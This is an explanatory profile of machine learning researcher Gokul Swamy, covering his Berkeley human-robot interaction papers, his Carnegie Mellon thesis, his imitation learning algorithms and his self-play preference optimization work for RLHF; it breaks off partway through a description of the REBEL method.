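# Gokul Swamy: career and research from Berkeley to Carnegie Mellon

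## Education, internships and posts from Berkeley to 2026

Gokul Swamy is a machine learning researcher who studies how robots and language models can learn from their own experience and from people's demonstrations and preferences. He earned bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of California, Berkeley, then moved to the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where he defended his doctoral thesis in April 2026. His papers range from small simulated driving problems to training large language models. Most of them address the difficulty that people can often recognise or demonstrate good behaviour without being able to write down what makes it good.

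### Basic concepts

A car learning to drive from a human driver observes its situation at each moment (its speed, its lane, the vehicles nearby) and chooses an action, such as braking or steering left. The rule it uses to choose is its policy. A language model is itself a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

An engineer could train the car with reinforcement learning (RL), letting it drive and adjusting its policy to increase its reward. This requires a reward function, which scores how good an action is in a given situation, perhaps with a small bonus for forward progress and a heavy penalty for a collision. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over the task's T steps, where T is called the horizon. The reward function is hard to write because most good drivers could not say exactly how much delay is worth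 how much risk when merging into traffic.

In imitation learning, the engineer records an expert's driving and trains the policy on the recordings, without giving the car a reward function. In behavioural cloning, the simplest version, the car learns to predict the driver's action in each recorded situation. A good driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings contain little about how to recover from a drift. This leads to compounding errors, in which a policy that strays slightly reaches a situation the driver never showed, makes another mistake there, and strays further.

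Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) first uses the recordings to infer a reward function under which the driver's behaviour is best, then trains a policy on that reward function. The car practises during training and so encounters its own mistakes, but this takes a lot of trial and error.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from judgements instead of demonstrations. A person compares two merges, or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which scores each output, and then uses RL to train the policy to produce outputs that score higher.

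### Berkeley: should a robot model the people around it?

At Berkeley, Swamy worked with Anca Dragan, who studies human-robot interaction. *Gokul Swamy*, a profile by the machine learning podcast TWIML AI, gives the subject of his master's work as "Learning with Humans in the Loop". His public profiles do not date either degree, but two papers from 2019 list him at Berkeley, and both closely fit that subject.

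The earlier paper, *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), took up an old argument in robotics. It compared three ways for a robot to deal with a nearby human (HRI stands for human-robot interaction). A "model-free" robot learns its own policy by trial and error, without predicting the human. A "black-box" robot trains a neural network to predict the human's next moves and plans around the prediction. A robot with a "theory of mind" also assumes that the human wants something. It treats the human's reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from other cars and forward progress, and uses inverse RL to find the weights.

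Once it has the weights, the theory-of-mind robot plans in two layers. For each plan it might follow, it works out which response would give the human the most reward. It then chooses the plan that would give the robot the most reward if the human responded that way, takes the first step, observes what the human actually did, and plans again. This method makes the strong assumption that the human knows the robot's plan in advance.

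The test was a merge on a simulated three-lane road. The robot car starts in the middle lane, with a car driven by a simulated human behind it and two trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes. The robot can let the human pass and then move left, or it can move left first, in which case the human slows down to make room. Moving first earns considerably more reward, but only a robot that accounts for its influence on the human will plan to do this. In the first round of experiments, the simulated human planned five steps ahead with exactly the kind of reward function that the theory-of-mind robot assumed.

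Under those favorable conditions, the theory-of-mind robot could merge in front of the human without any data from the task. The team had pre-trained both kinds of predictive model on data from a human driving alone. From that data, the theory-of-mind model had learned that the human avoids collisions, which was enough to predict that the human would yield. The black-box network had no examples of a driver reacting to another car, so it predicted no reaction and its robot stayed back.

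More data did not improve the robot's model of the human. Recordings of the human near a car driving at constant speed made no difference, and neither did data from the robot's own driving. Because the robot never tried to cut in, it recorded no examples of people giving way, and its model stayed the same. It caught up with its rival only when the team supplied data from the optimal policy, which a real robot would not have, and even then it needed roughly ten times as much data. The model-free robot, which used a standard RL algorithm, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still performed far worse. That comparison was a little unfair, since the other robots had a model of the cars' physics and could plan with it.

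Real people will never match a robot's theory of them, so Swamy and colleagues then simulated drivers who violated the theory in eight ways. One driver had blind spots, another planned only a single step ahead, and another panicked and stopped when a car came within two lengths behind. An "aggressive" driver tried to stay in front of the robot. The black-box network mostly caught up with the theory-based model but did not overtake it, though one would expect it to do so with enough data because it makes no assumptions that could be wrong.

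The robot using theory of mind earned more reward, despite understanding the human less accurately, because two errors cancelled out. Its model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, and its planner looked only a few steps ahead. The false prediction led the robot to merge, which was a mistake over those few steps but increased the reward over the whole drive.

Swamy and colleagues' paper gives little guidance on which kind of model to build. They expected black-box models to do better in general, given enough data of the right kind, and they had designed the task so that influence over the human would matter. In an earlier version, the robot came up from behind and had to get the human to move over, and almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan. No real person drove in any of the experiments. The paper's more durable result is that predicting people well does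 not guarantee acting well around them, and later work with better data supports it. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) fitted models of human behaviour to real human datasets for highway driving and for handing over objects, then trained RL policies against each model. The models that looked most human by the usual measures did not reliably produce the best robot policies, and the pattern differed between the two tasks.

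### One operator, many robots

Swamy's other Berkeley paper addressed how one person can oversee many robots that mostly manage alone but sometimes need a human to take the controls. An operator of delivery robots, for example, might be able to watch four and see which is in trouble, but lose track with twelve. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the operator's priorities while the fleet is small and applying them when it is large. Swamy wrote the paper with Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Dragan, and it was published at the robotics conference ICRA in 2020. It was also among the results of UC Berkeley's *Scalable Collaborative Human–Robot Learning (SCHooL)* project, which ran from 2017 to 2021 with funding from the US National Science Foundation.

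The method has four phases:

1. The operator drives a single robot, and the robots learn a policy from the recordings. The paper used a deliberately crude one, which copies the operator's action from the most similar recorded situation.
2. The operator manages a few robots and switches between them at will. A small neural network learns a score φ(s) for each robot's situation s, so that the scores explain the switches.
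3. The fleet grows. The system computes every robot's score and hands the operator the robot with the highest.
4. The operator's new driving goes back into the training data for the robots' own policy.

The second phase carries most of the weight, and it rests on a rule from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. The rule gives the probability that the operator picks robot i as

P(i) = exp φ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp φ(sⱼ),

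where the sum runs over all the robots in view. If three robots have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the operator picks them about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. Each choice is thus evidence about *relative* need. A simpler method would sort situations into those where the operator stepped in and those where the operator did not, but it would misread a robot that needed help and went without because another needed it more. Since each robot's score depends on its own situation alone, the rule extends to a fleet of any size.

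With two options, Luce's rule becomes the formula that developers commonly use in RLHF to turn a person's choice between two answers into a score for each. Swamy was inferring a hidden scoring function from human choices several years before he worked on language models.

The team first tried the method with a simulated operator in the video game Doom, where each robot had to cross three rooms, avoid hazards and collect health packs. The system learned from fleets of four robots and then had to manage twelve. Its top choice matched the simulated operator's true preference 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler method. This was the easy case because a simulated operator follows fixed preferences that the experimenters know.

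Twelve people, with an average age of 21, then tested the system. Each managed twelve robots, choosing freely between them in one condition and letting the system choose every fifteen time steps in the other. The teams of human and robots earned significantly more reward with the system's help. Participants also found the job easier with it: the average rating for ease was 4.50 out of 7, just above neutral, against 2.92 without it. They felt more successful too, but after they saw their actual scores, the difference shrank to 3.25 against 2.92 and was no longer statistically significant. In the fourth phase, retraining the robots on the operators' new driving improved their policy only slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

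A demonstration with small wheeled robots on a laboratory floor also favoured the system, but it involved only three robots and one operator, who was one of the paper's authors. Swamy and colleagues raised two further doubts. In a complicated task, learning which robot to help might be as hard as learning to drive. Operators may also change their habits as a fleet grows, in which case their choices with four robots would be a poor guide to their choices with forty.

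It is also unclear how much control the operator should keep. A pilot version of the system only highlighted the robot it recommended, but users found this confusing and preferred automatic switching. Later researchers have wanted to give operators a larger role. *HECTOR* (2026), on supervising robot fleets, treats scaled autonomy as one strand of earlier work and argues that many existing approaches give operators too little support for checking and correcting plans while the robots are running. The study of twelve young people playing a video game is too limited to settle the question, and an operator responsible for real vehicles may well want to see why the system has switched them to another robot.

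### Internships

Swamy spent five summers in industry. Stanford Data Science's profile *Gokul Swamy* gives the field of each, without years:

- SpaceX: machine learning.
- NVIDIA: perception, the part of a self-driving system that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings.
- Aurora, a self-driving company: motion planning, which decides the vehicle's path.
- Microsoft: world models, which predict how an environment will change in response to an action.
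- Google: large language models.

TWIML AI names the first four but not Google, so Google was probably the last. The list moves from vehicles to language models, as his research did. His 2024 paper on learning from conflicting preferences is connected with his time at Google.

### Carnegie Mellon: advisers and collaborators

According to the CMU Robotics Institute, Swamy had two advisers at Carnegie Mellon, J. Andrew (Drew) Bagnell and Zhiwei Steven Wu. Bagnell, a consulting professor, says on his Institute page that he aims to design algorithms that let systems observe their own operation and improve, which is close to a description of Swamy's thesis. Wu is a machine learning theorist, and much of the joint work takes a theorist's approach, first establishing which guarantees a learning method can offer and then building a method that meets them.

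The fourth regular member of the group was Sanjiban Choudhury, a roboticist who worked at Aurora and later joined Cornell University. He, Swamy and the two advisers wrote "Of Moments and Matching" (2021), which explains when imitation methods can avoid compounding errors. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), also about imitation learning, cites that paper and two of Swamy's from 2022. One of the 2022 papers concerns experts who act on information that the learner cannot see, such as a driver who knows that the road ahead is icy. The group wrote the other with Nived Rajaraman, Jiantao Jiao, Kannan Ramchandran and Matt Peng.

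By August 2023, Swamy had discussed his papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning in TWIML AI's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without RL with Gokul Swamy* (2023). The main paper was about making inverse RL work with far less trial and error. Juntao Ren, then an undergraduate, became a co-author on his imitation learning research. Wen Sun of Cornell and his students worked with Swamy on language models. He and four co-authors, including Andrea Bajcsy, who leads the CMU Intent Lab, also wrote a 2025 paper on learning safety constraints.

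### Teaching, awards and the thesis

In 2023 Swamy sat on the committee for Callaghan's master's thesis, *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, about the different ways a person can teach a robot. In November 2024 he announced on his homepage that he, Bagnell and Wu were teaching a course on the algorithmic foundations of interactive learning. The course covered imitation for robots and RLHF for language models as applications of the same principles, an unusual pairing because the two subjects have largely separate literatures. In November 2025 he reported that he had been selected as a Rising Star in data science and robotics and had received the Robotics Institute's first Outstanding Graduate Teaching Assistant Award.

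Swamy defended his thesis, "Efficient Interactive Learning: Learning More From Less", on 20 April 2026. Bagnell and Wu chaired the committee, and the other members were Geoffrey J. Gordon of Carnegie Mellon and Arthur Gretton of University College London. In the abstract, which appears in the CMU Robotics Institute's *RI PhD Thesis* (2026), he observes that developers are running out of human-made data to collect from the internet, while robots and language models remain far from perfect. Agents could in principle learn from experience they gather themselves, but he identifies two obstacles, which he calls exploration and specification.

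Swamy had met both problems, exploration and specification, at Berkeley in settings small enough to simulate. Exploration means having the right experiences. The black-box robot of 2019 never tried to merge in front of the human, so it could not learn from its own driving that the human would yield. Specification means knowing whether an experience was good or bad. The fleet operator had a clear sense of which robot needed help but no formula for it, so the system had to infer one from the operator's choices.

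The thesis, which Carnegie Mellon catalogues as *Efficient Interactive Learning*, has four parts. The first covers when a learner needs to interact with its environment and when interaction is enough. The second develops imitation learning methods that teach a policy to recover from its own mistakes without exploring everything. The third covers preferences and what a developer should do when people's judgements conflict. The fourth presents the argument that training a reward model and then using RL can get more out of a fixed dataset than training the policy on it directly.

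In May 2026 Swamy's homepage described him as a recent graduate on the job market. As of early December 2026 there was no public record of a new post.

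## Learning from demonstrations: the papers of 2021 and 2023

The first two parts of Swamy's thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning*, grew out of papers on imitation learning that he and his co-authors published between 2021 and 2024. In the 2021 paper, they analyzed how badly a policy can perform if it learns only from recordings, and how much practice or expert advice improves the worst case. In the 2023 paper, they tried to reduce the amount of practice needed.

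### Matching an expert on an unknown reward

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, start from the quantity that an imitator ought to minimise, which they call the imitation gap:

J(expert) − J(learner),

where J is the expected total reward over the T steps of the task. A developer cannot calculate the gap without knowing the reward function. But suppose the developer can name a class of candidates that contains the true one, such as every weighted sum of speed, distance from the kerb and harshness of braking. The gap under the true reward can be no larger than the gap under the worst candidate. If the learner does as well as the expert on every candidate, the gap is therefore zero, and the developer never has to find out which candidate was right. The expected value of one of these functions is a moment, and the approach is known as moment matching.

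Training takes the form of a game between the policy π and a second model, the discriminator, which picks a function f:

min over π, max over f, of J_f(expert) − J_f(π).

Here J_f is the total score under f. If the learner brakes harder than the expert, the discriminator picks a function that penalises hard braking. The policy learns to brake more gently, and the discriminator then picks a function that penalises the next difference. Training never quite removes every difference, so let ε be the average difference per step that the discriminator can still find at the end.

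How large a gap a given ε allows depends on what the discriminator compares:

- **Reward moments** score single steps of the learner's own attempts against the expert's. The learner needs access to the environment, real or simulated. The gap is at most O(εT), where O(·) leaves out constant factors.
- **Off-policy Q moments** use Q-values. A Q-value is the total reward to expect from taking an action now and following some policy afterwards. The discriminator compares the learner's choices with the expert's in the recorded situations only, so training needs nothing but the recordings. Behavioural cloning belongs here, and the gap can reach O(εT²).
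- **On-policy Q moments** make a similar comparison in situations that the learner gets itself into. This takes both the environment and an expert who will answer queries about what to do there. The best-known method of this type is DAgger, which Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon, later a member of Swamy's thesis committee, developed with Stéphane Ross in 2011. The bound is O(εHT).

The bounds follow from how much a wrong action can cost. A reward function scores each step between −1 and 1, so an error of ε per step adds up to something proportional to εT. A Q-value covers the whole remainder of the task and can be as large as T, which means that each of the T steps can contribute εT. With an expert on call, a wrong action costs only what the expert would lose in putting it right, and H is the limit on that loss. Formally, a problem is H-recoverable if, for every situation s, every action a and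 every candidate Q-function f of the expert,

|f(s, a) − E[f(s, a′)]| < H,

where a′ is the action the expert would take. Roughly, H is the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

A walk along a cliff edge shows how far apart the bounds can be. One wrong action sends the walker over the edge with no way back up, and the walker loses one point for every remaining step. Suppose the task has T = 100 steps and the average error per step is ε = 0.001. A learner trained only on recordings can reach that error by choosing wrongly 10% of the time at the first step and never at the other 99, since 0.1 spread over 100 steps averages 0.001. It looks 99.9% accurate, but when it walks, it has a 10% chance of falling at once and losing about 100 points, so its expected loss is about 10. Under reward matching, the discriminator also evaluates the walks that end at the bottom,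 so an error of 0.001 per step means an expected loss of only 0.1 over the whole task.

Reward matching does not make the cliff any safer, however. It counts all the reward lost in a fall, so to reach the same ε the learner can fall only about once in a thousand walks instead of once in ten. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that where mistakes are permanent, the learner's rate of wrong actions may have to shrink in proportion to the length of the task. On the cliff, even the expert could not climb back up, so H is about as large as T and the bound with an expert on call is no better than cloning's. On a motorway, by contrast, a good driver corrects a drift within moments, so H is small and the bound comes close to that of reward matching.

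The team built a new algorithm of each type and tested them mostly on simulated robots. AdRIL, which matches reward moments, beat GAIL, a popular earlier method of the same type, in every environment. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, it also needed far less data than cloning. In another test, a toy drone flew through a forest. The expert passed some trees on the left and some on the right, so a learner that copied the average flew straight into a tree. DAgger also crashed, because it averaged the expert's corrections too. The new algorithm, DAeQuIL, got through when the team used moments that rewarded swerving in either direction.

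Given enough recordings, though, plain behavioural cloning also matched the expert on the simulated robots. The thesis puts "enough" at 25 demonstrations.

### Where behavioural cloning falls short

Swamy argues that the T² bound can still matter in practice, even if 25 recordings are enough on the standard benchmarks, because those benchmarks leave out much of what makes imitation hard. The simulated learner has the same body as the expert and sees everything the expert sees, so it can in principle copy the expert exactly. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), which Swamy co-wrote with Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, studies the case where it cannot. For example, a humanoid robot has different joints from the person it imitates, and a self-driving car may fail to recognise a hand gesture that a human driver would understand.

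A learner like this will make some mistakes however much data it has. The paper argues that it must practise to find out which ones are serious. This seems a stronger case for practice than the T² bound alone, because more data might reduce ε but cannot change how a robot's joints move.

Two papers from 2022 had already examined particular mismatches. In one, *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) considered an expert who knows something the learner has to work out along the way. In their toy version, one of five levers is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one, but the learner gets only unreliable feedback after each pull. A cloned policy starts with a random lever, treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, and may go on pulling the same lever regardless of the feedback. In one setting, it was still right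 only a fifth of the time after 2,000 steps, whereas a policy trained through interaction matched the expert. Cloning worked in other settings, but a slight change in the noise could make it fail.

The other mismatch is noise that persists over several steps. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), gives the example of a pilot flying a quadcopter in a steady wind, where a learner will copy the drift along with the pilot's intended actions. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues used instrumental variable regression, a technique from econometrics, to separate the two without further input from the pilot.

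*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous*, a later theoretical paper, gives a worse result for cloning when actions vary smoothly, as steering angles do. It proves that a smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings can have an error exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its training error, even when the system is stable and the expert's behaviour is smooth. This does not contradict the T² bound, because the bound's ε already weights each wrong action by the harm it does later, and a steering error that looks tiny in training may do great harm later.

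### Practising from the expert's situations

Practice can take many trials, a drawback the 2021 paper acknowledged. Suppose every action leads to a new situation, so that the possible courses of a task branch like a tree. With |A| actions and T steps there are |A|^T paths, and reward matching may require the learner to search all of them. Two actions and 20 steps give 1,048,576 paths. Cloning only has to choose between two branches at each of 20 points, for a total of 40 options. Inverse RL may have to repeat the large search many times, because the policy has to adapt each time the discriminator changes the reward function.

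In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues objected that the usual method copies an expert by solving one reinforcement learning (RL) problem after another, even though copying ought to be easier than RL. They proposed also using the demonstrations to choose where the learner starts its practice, since they show where a good policy spends its time. A robot that always starts at the entrance to a maze may wander for a long time before it finds the exit. If it starts one step from the exit, then two steps away, and so on, it has very little to search each time.

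The paper turns this idea into two algorithms. One, called MMDP, works backwards through the task:

1. It places the learner in situations that the expert reached at the last step and trains a policy for that step alone.
2. It moves back one step, places the learner in the expert's situations there, and tries out actions. The policy it has already trained finishes the task, which shows what each action leads to.
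3. It repeats this until it reaches the first step.

Each round involves choosing a single action, so the search never branches. But this produces a separate policy for every step, which is impractical for a task of 1,000 steps. The other algorithm, NRMM, trains a single policy. It resets the learner to a random moment from the demonstrations, tries a random action, then follows the current policy for the rest of the task.

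In the worst case, standard inverse RL needs a number of interactions proportional to |A|^T just to bring the gap below half of the best achievable reward. Each round of either new algorithm needs a number that grows with T³|A|², which is polynomial instead of exponential. The resets remove the search through the whole environment, but the learner still acts and improves its score, and the practical version runs on standard RL algorithms, so the paper's title slightly overstates the change.

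In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. The learner practises in situations the expert reached, but it may not be able to reach them by itself. Its errors can therefore compound again, and the bound on the imitation gap goes back up to order T², the same worst case as cloning, which needs no practice.

Swamy and colleagues use a small example to explain why resets are still worth having. A walker moves along a grid with three rows and earns reward for staying in the top two. The expert always keeps to the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step mistakenly moves down with probability εT. Cloning copies the expert's first step and goes straight ahead, so the mistake would take the walker to the bottom row. The expected loss is εT(T − 1), or 9.9 points with the numbers from the cliff example. MMDP plays out the rest of the walk before choosing the first step. It goes up first,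 because a slip from the top row ends in the middle, and it loses no reward. Resets therefore let a learner allow for its own weaknesses, provided that its mistakes leave some room for recovery.

FILTER, the practical version, resets the learner to a situation from the demonstrations with probability α and otherwise uses the task's normal start. Setting α to 1 gives NRMM, and setting it to 0 gives roughly standard inverse RL. The resets are meant to help the learner find a decent policy quickly, while the normal starts are meant to keep errors from compounding. The theory supports this only in part, because a policy that does well on a mixture of starts may still do badly on one of them. In the experiments, an even mix worked best for simulated walking and running, and resets alone worked best in a maze.

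The team gave every method 25 demonstrations and trained it with 10 random seeds. Cloning would have matched the expert on the walking and running tasks, so the team made those harder by sometimes replacing the learner's chosen action with a random one. FILTER outperformed both cloning and a strengthened version of standard inverse RL on four of the five environments. The random actions are somewhat artificial, but they push the learner off the expert's path, as a mismatched body or a gust of wind would.

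### Robots that cannot be reset

Swamy and colleagues acknowledged that their method rests on a basic assumption that the robot can be reset to any position, including halfway through a stride. A simulator can do this, but nobody can do it with a real robot in a kitchen. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to keep the benefit of these resets without needing them.

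Ren and colleagues built on a point that Swamy had at first got wrong. Many inverse RL methods find the best possible policy for each reward function that the discriminator produces. The expert may be far from the best under that function, so practice near the expert's path could miss the best policy. In an early draft of the 2023 paper, Swamy and his co-authors concluded that resets would not work with such methods. They corrected this in the published version, explaining that the learner only needs a policy that does as well as the expert. Ren and colleagues showed that the learner only has to match the expert on average over the whole sequence of reward functions. This allows the use of any RL algorithm with that property, including some that need no resets.

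One of their two methods, HyPE, trains the policy on a mixture of the learner's own experience and the expert's recordings, which show good behaviour that the learner would otherwise have to find by trial and error. The other, HyPER, uses the same mixture to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then resets the learner inside that model, so the real robot only has to try out the resulting policies.

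On simulated walking and running, again with random actions mixed in, both methods learned from fewer interactions than FILTER. Ren and colleagues suspect this is because FILTER uses only the situations, not the actions, from the expert's recordings when it trains the policy, while the new methods use both. In a large maze, FILTER and the other earlier interactive methods scored zero. HyPE made some progress but beat cloning only with real resets, which HyPER did not need.

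FILTER's result of zero needs explaining, because the 2023 paper had reported record results on this kind of maze. According to a footnote in the 2024 paper, the strongest of those results also used the expert's data to train the policy, which the 2023 paper did not mention. The maze results are therefore poor evidence of what resets can do by themselves.

Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER where a simulator allows resets, and HyPER where the developer can model the environment well, as with a home robot that does many jobs in one kitchen. HyPE requires the least, but its guarantees depend on strong mathematical assumptions. The thesis reports that HyPER performed worse with only five demonstrations, probably because they were too few to learn a good model. All these experiments took place in simulation, so the methods' suitability for real robots is still mostly untested.

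Even where resets are possible, the expert's situations may be the wrong places to practise. A humanoid could learn to finish a slam dunk from a starting point near the rim and still be unable to jump that high, so it would do better to practise a layup. Using a 2024 result by Jia and colleagues, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first show that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy from an amount of practice that grows only polynomially with the length of the task, even if it can consult an expert.

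They then identify a condition under which resets do work. In one of the expert's situations, the best improvement that the learner's range of policies allows may fall short of the best that any action could bring. This shortfall, in the worst case over reward functions and current policies, adds to the final gap in proportion to T. If it stays constant as tasks get longer, the learner's limitations do not lead to errors that grow with T².

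Their algorithm, GUITAR, can also reset the learner to situations from other data, ideally from a robot with the same body. This data does not have to come from an expert, but it should cover the situations that the learner's best achievable policy would visit. In one test, a barrier in a maze blocked the expert's route, and GUITAR was the only interactive method that found another way to the goal. In another, the learner's limbs differed in length from the expert's. FILTER could not run because matching the expert's pose would have meant deforming the learner's body. GUITAR learned faster than standard inverse RL, and cloning did poorly.

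The main experiments took the extra situations from the best policy available to the learner, which a developer would not have in advance. GUITAR still depends on resets, so a robot outside a simulator would also need something like HyPER's learned model. The analysis does not account for whether a policy can recover from its mistakes, so it leaves out the reason the cliff is dangerous.

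## Learning from conflicting preferences: the 2024 paper and its successors

Imitation needs an expert who can do the task. For many language model tasks, such as writing a tactful letter, people who can pick the better of two attempts are easier to find. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on such choices. But people disagree, and their combined choices can contradict each other. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) asked what a policy should learn in that case. Swamy did most of the work as a student researcher at Google.

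### A cycle that no scores can fit

The reward model in standard RLHF gives each output a single score, usually by the two-option form of Luce's rule, which Swamy had used for robot fleets:

P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

Training adjusts the scores r until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose three raters rank three answers to the same question:

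| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). Each rater's own preferences are consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are added up.

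If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting reward model scores all three answers the same. In practice, a few extra comparisons or a slightly imperfect fit will put one answer ahead, and RL can turn a tiny lead into a policy that gives that answer almost every time. If that answer is A, rater 2 nearly always gets their least favorite.

### The minimax winner

When a randomly chosen rater decides, a policy that always answers A loses two times in three to a policy that always answers C. Always answering B or always answering C is no better, since each also loses two times in three to one of the other answers.

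A policy that picks one of the three at random, with equal probability, has no such weakness. Against a rival that always answers C, it wins a third of the time when it picks A, two thirds of the time when it picks B, and half the time when it picks C, counting a tie as half a win. Its overall win rate is

(1/3 + 2/3 + 1/2) / 3 = 1/2.

The sum comes out the same against A and against B, and therefore against any mixture of the three.

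The even mix is the minimax winner of this example. In general, the minimax winner is the policy π that solves

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

The minimax criterion selects the policy with the highest win rate against its own worst rival, meaning the one that beats it most often. No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because the rival might be an exact copy. The minimax theorem of game theory ensures that some policy, possibly a randomized one, guarantees one half.

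The minimax winner comes from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Swamy and his co-authors trace it to work by Kreweras in 1965, with later contributions by Simpson, Kramer and Fishburn. When preferences are consistent and a reward function does explain the choices, the minimax winner is the best policy under that function.

### One policy playing itself

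The obvious way to find a minimax winner is to train two policies against each other, as earlier researchers did. This means storing two models, and such training is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues proved that one policy is enough. For a language model, their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), would work as follows:

1. Sample several outputs to the same prompt from the current policy.
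2. Ask a judge, either a person or a model, to compare every pair.
3. Give each output a reward equal to the share of its comparisons that it won.
4. Update the policy with a standard RL algorithm, then start again with fresh outputs.

The rewards change as the policy changes. If the policy has drifted towards answer A, any sampled C wins most of its comparisons and earns a high reward. Once C becomes common, B starts to win.

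The second player is unnecessary because the game is symmetric. One player's win is the other's loss, and the judge's decision does not depend on which player produced which output. If both players start with the same policy and use the same learning rule, they face identical problems and make identical updates in every round, so a developer can delete one of them without changing the result.

The proof works for any learning rule whose average regret goes to zero over time. Regret is how much more the best fixed policy, chosen with hindsight, would have won over all of training. If Reg(T) is the regret after T rounds, the average of the policies from those rounds is within 2·Reg(T)/T of a minimax winner.

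That guarantee covers the average policy, which may not resemble the last one. On the cycle, the policy might keep moving from A to C to B without settling, even as the time it spends on each evens out. The practical version of SPO returns the single policy that did best on validation data, so a developer who wants a stable mixture may not get one. Swamy and colleagues point to learning rules whose final policy converges in theory, but list the general problem as open.

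### Tests on simulated robots

All the preference judgments in the experiments came from formulas. The team compared SPO with a reward model continually retrained on new comparisons, a stronger baseline than the fixed reward model of standard RLHF. The baseline did worse when they froze its reward model partway through.

In the simplest test, three groups' preferences over three options formed a cycle when combined. Over 50 million training steps, SPO's average choices almost exactly matched the minimax winner for a range of group sizes. The policy trained on the reward model typically settled on one option.

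A simulated four-legged robot then had to walk on a flat plane. The judge compared where two attempts ended. An attempt lost to any other that finished in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and finishing further out also helped, up to a distance of 10. Every direction therefore loses to another, so a minimax winner should spread its attempts evenly around a circle. During training, SPO's robot swept out full circles at a radius of about 10. This is the chasing behaviour described above, and only the average over training is a mixture of directions.

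Three further tests used standard control tasks without cycles:

- **Consistent preferences.** The judge always chose the attempt with the higher true reward, which is the ideal case for a reward model. SPO still learned as quickly or more quickly. It used 1 million calls to the judge against 2.5 million, though the team had not tuned either method to save calls.
- **Noisy preferences.** The team reversed some of the judge's choices at random. SPO kept up on some tasks but fell clearly behind on others, probably because a reward model averages out such errors.
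- **Preferences about a whole attempt.** The robot had to earn as much as possible while staying under a limit in the last quarter. A robot that earned at a steady rate could total at most four times the limit. SPO consistently passed that mark, while the reward model often failed to. This reward model scored each step separately, so it was badly suited to the task.

None of these results shows that SPO works for language models. The robots had no prompts, so SPO could save effort by comparing each new attempt with a queue of recent ones. Answers to different prompts can't be compared this way, so a language model has to produce several answers to each prompt. Developers also tend to have a fixed set of human choices, which they would first have to use to train a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The paper describes this set-up but does not test it, nor does it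 measure how often people's preferences about text form cycles.

### Do users want a mixture?

In the three-rater example, the even mix gives every rater their best, middle and worst answer equally often. Always answering A gives rater 1 their best answer, rater 3 their middle one and rater 2 their worst. The average rank is the same, so the mix does not make people happier overall. Its advantage is fairness, and Swamy and colleagues defend it because it leaves no large group consistently unhappy.

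On questions of fact, where random answers would be alarming, the minimax winner always gives the right answer if the raters agree on it. Where raters differ over taste, finding out who is asking would often be better than answering at random. SPO looks for a separate mixture of answers for each prompt, so it can adapt to the user, but only by using information in the prompt.

A less obvious problem is that the minimax winner can weight answers oddly. Suppose 60% of people care only that B is better than C, 20% care only that C is better than A, and 20% care only that A is better than B. Under the paper's formula for such cases, the minimax winner gives answer A 60% of the time, although most people have no opinion about A. No alternative beats this mixture on average, but it is hard to see why anyone would choose it for its own sake.

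### Simpler training, one turn at a time and over a conversation

SPO changes the reward and lets the developer choose the RL algorithm. For language models, the usual choice was PPO, which needs four large models in memory: the policy, a reference copy of it, the reward model, and a critic that predicts future reward. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) removed the critic. Zhaolin Gao of Cornell led the project, and Swamy was a co-author.

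REBEL starts from a known result. To raise the expected reward without moving far from the old policy, multiply the probability of each output y by exp(η r(y)), where η sets the size of the step, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling factor is hard to compute, but it is the same for every output to a given prompt. It therefore cancels when two outputs y and y′ are compared:

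(1/η) [ln(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) − ln(π_new(y′)/π_old(y′))] = r(y) − r(y′).

REBEL samples pairs of outputs, y and y′, and uses ordinary regression to train the policy so that the change in the log-odds of y against y′ is as close as possible to their difference in reward multiplied by a step-size parameter, η. If η is 1 and y scores 0.7 more than y′, the odds of y against y′ should roughly double.

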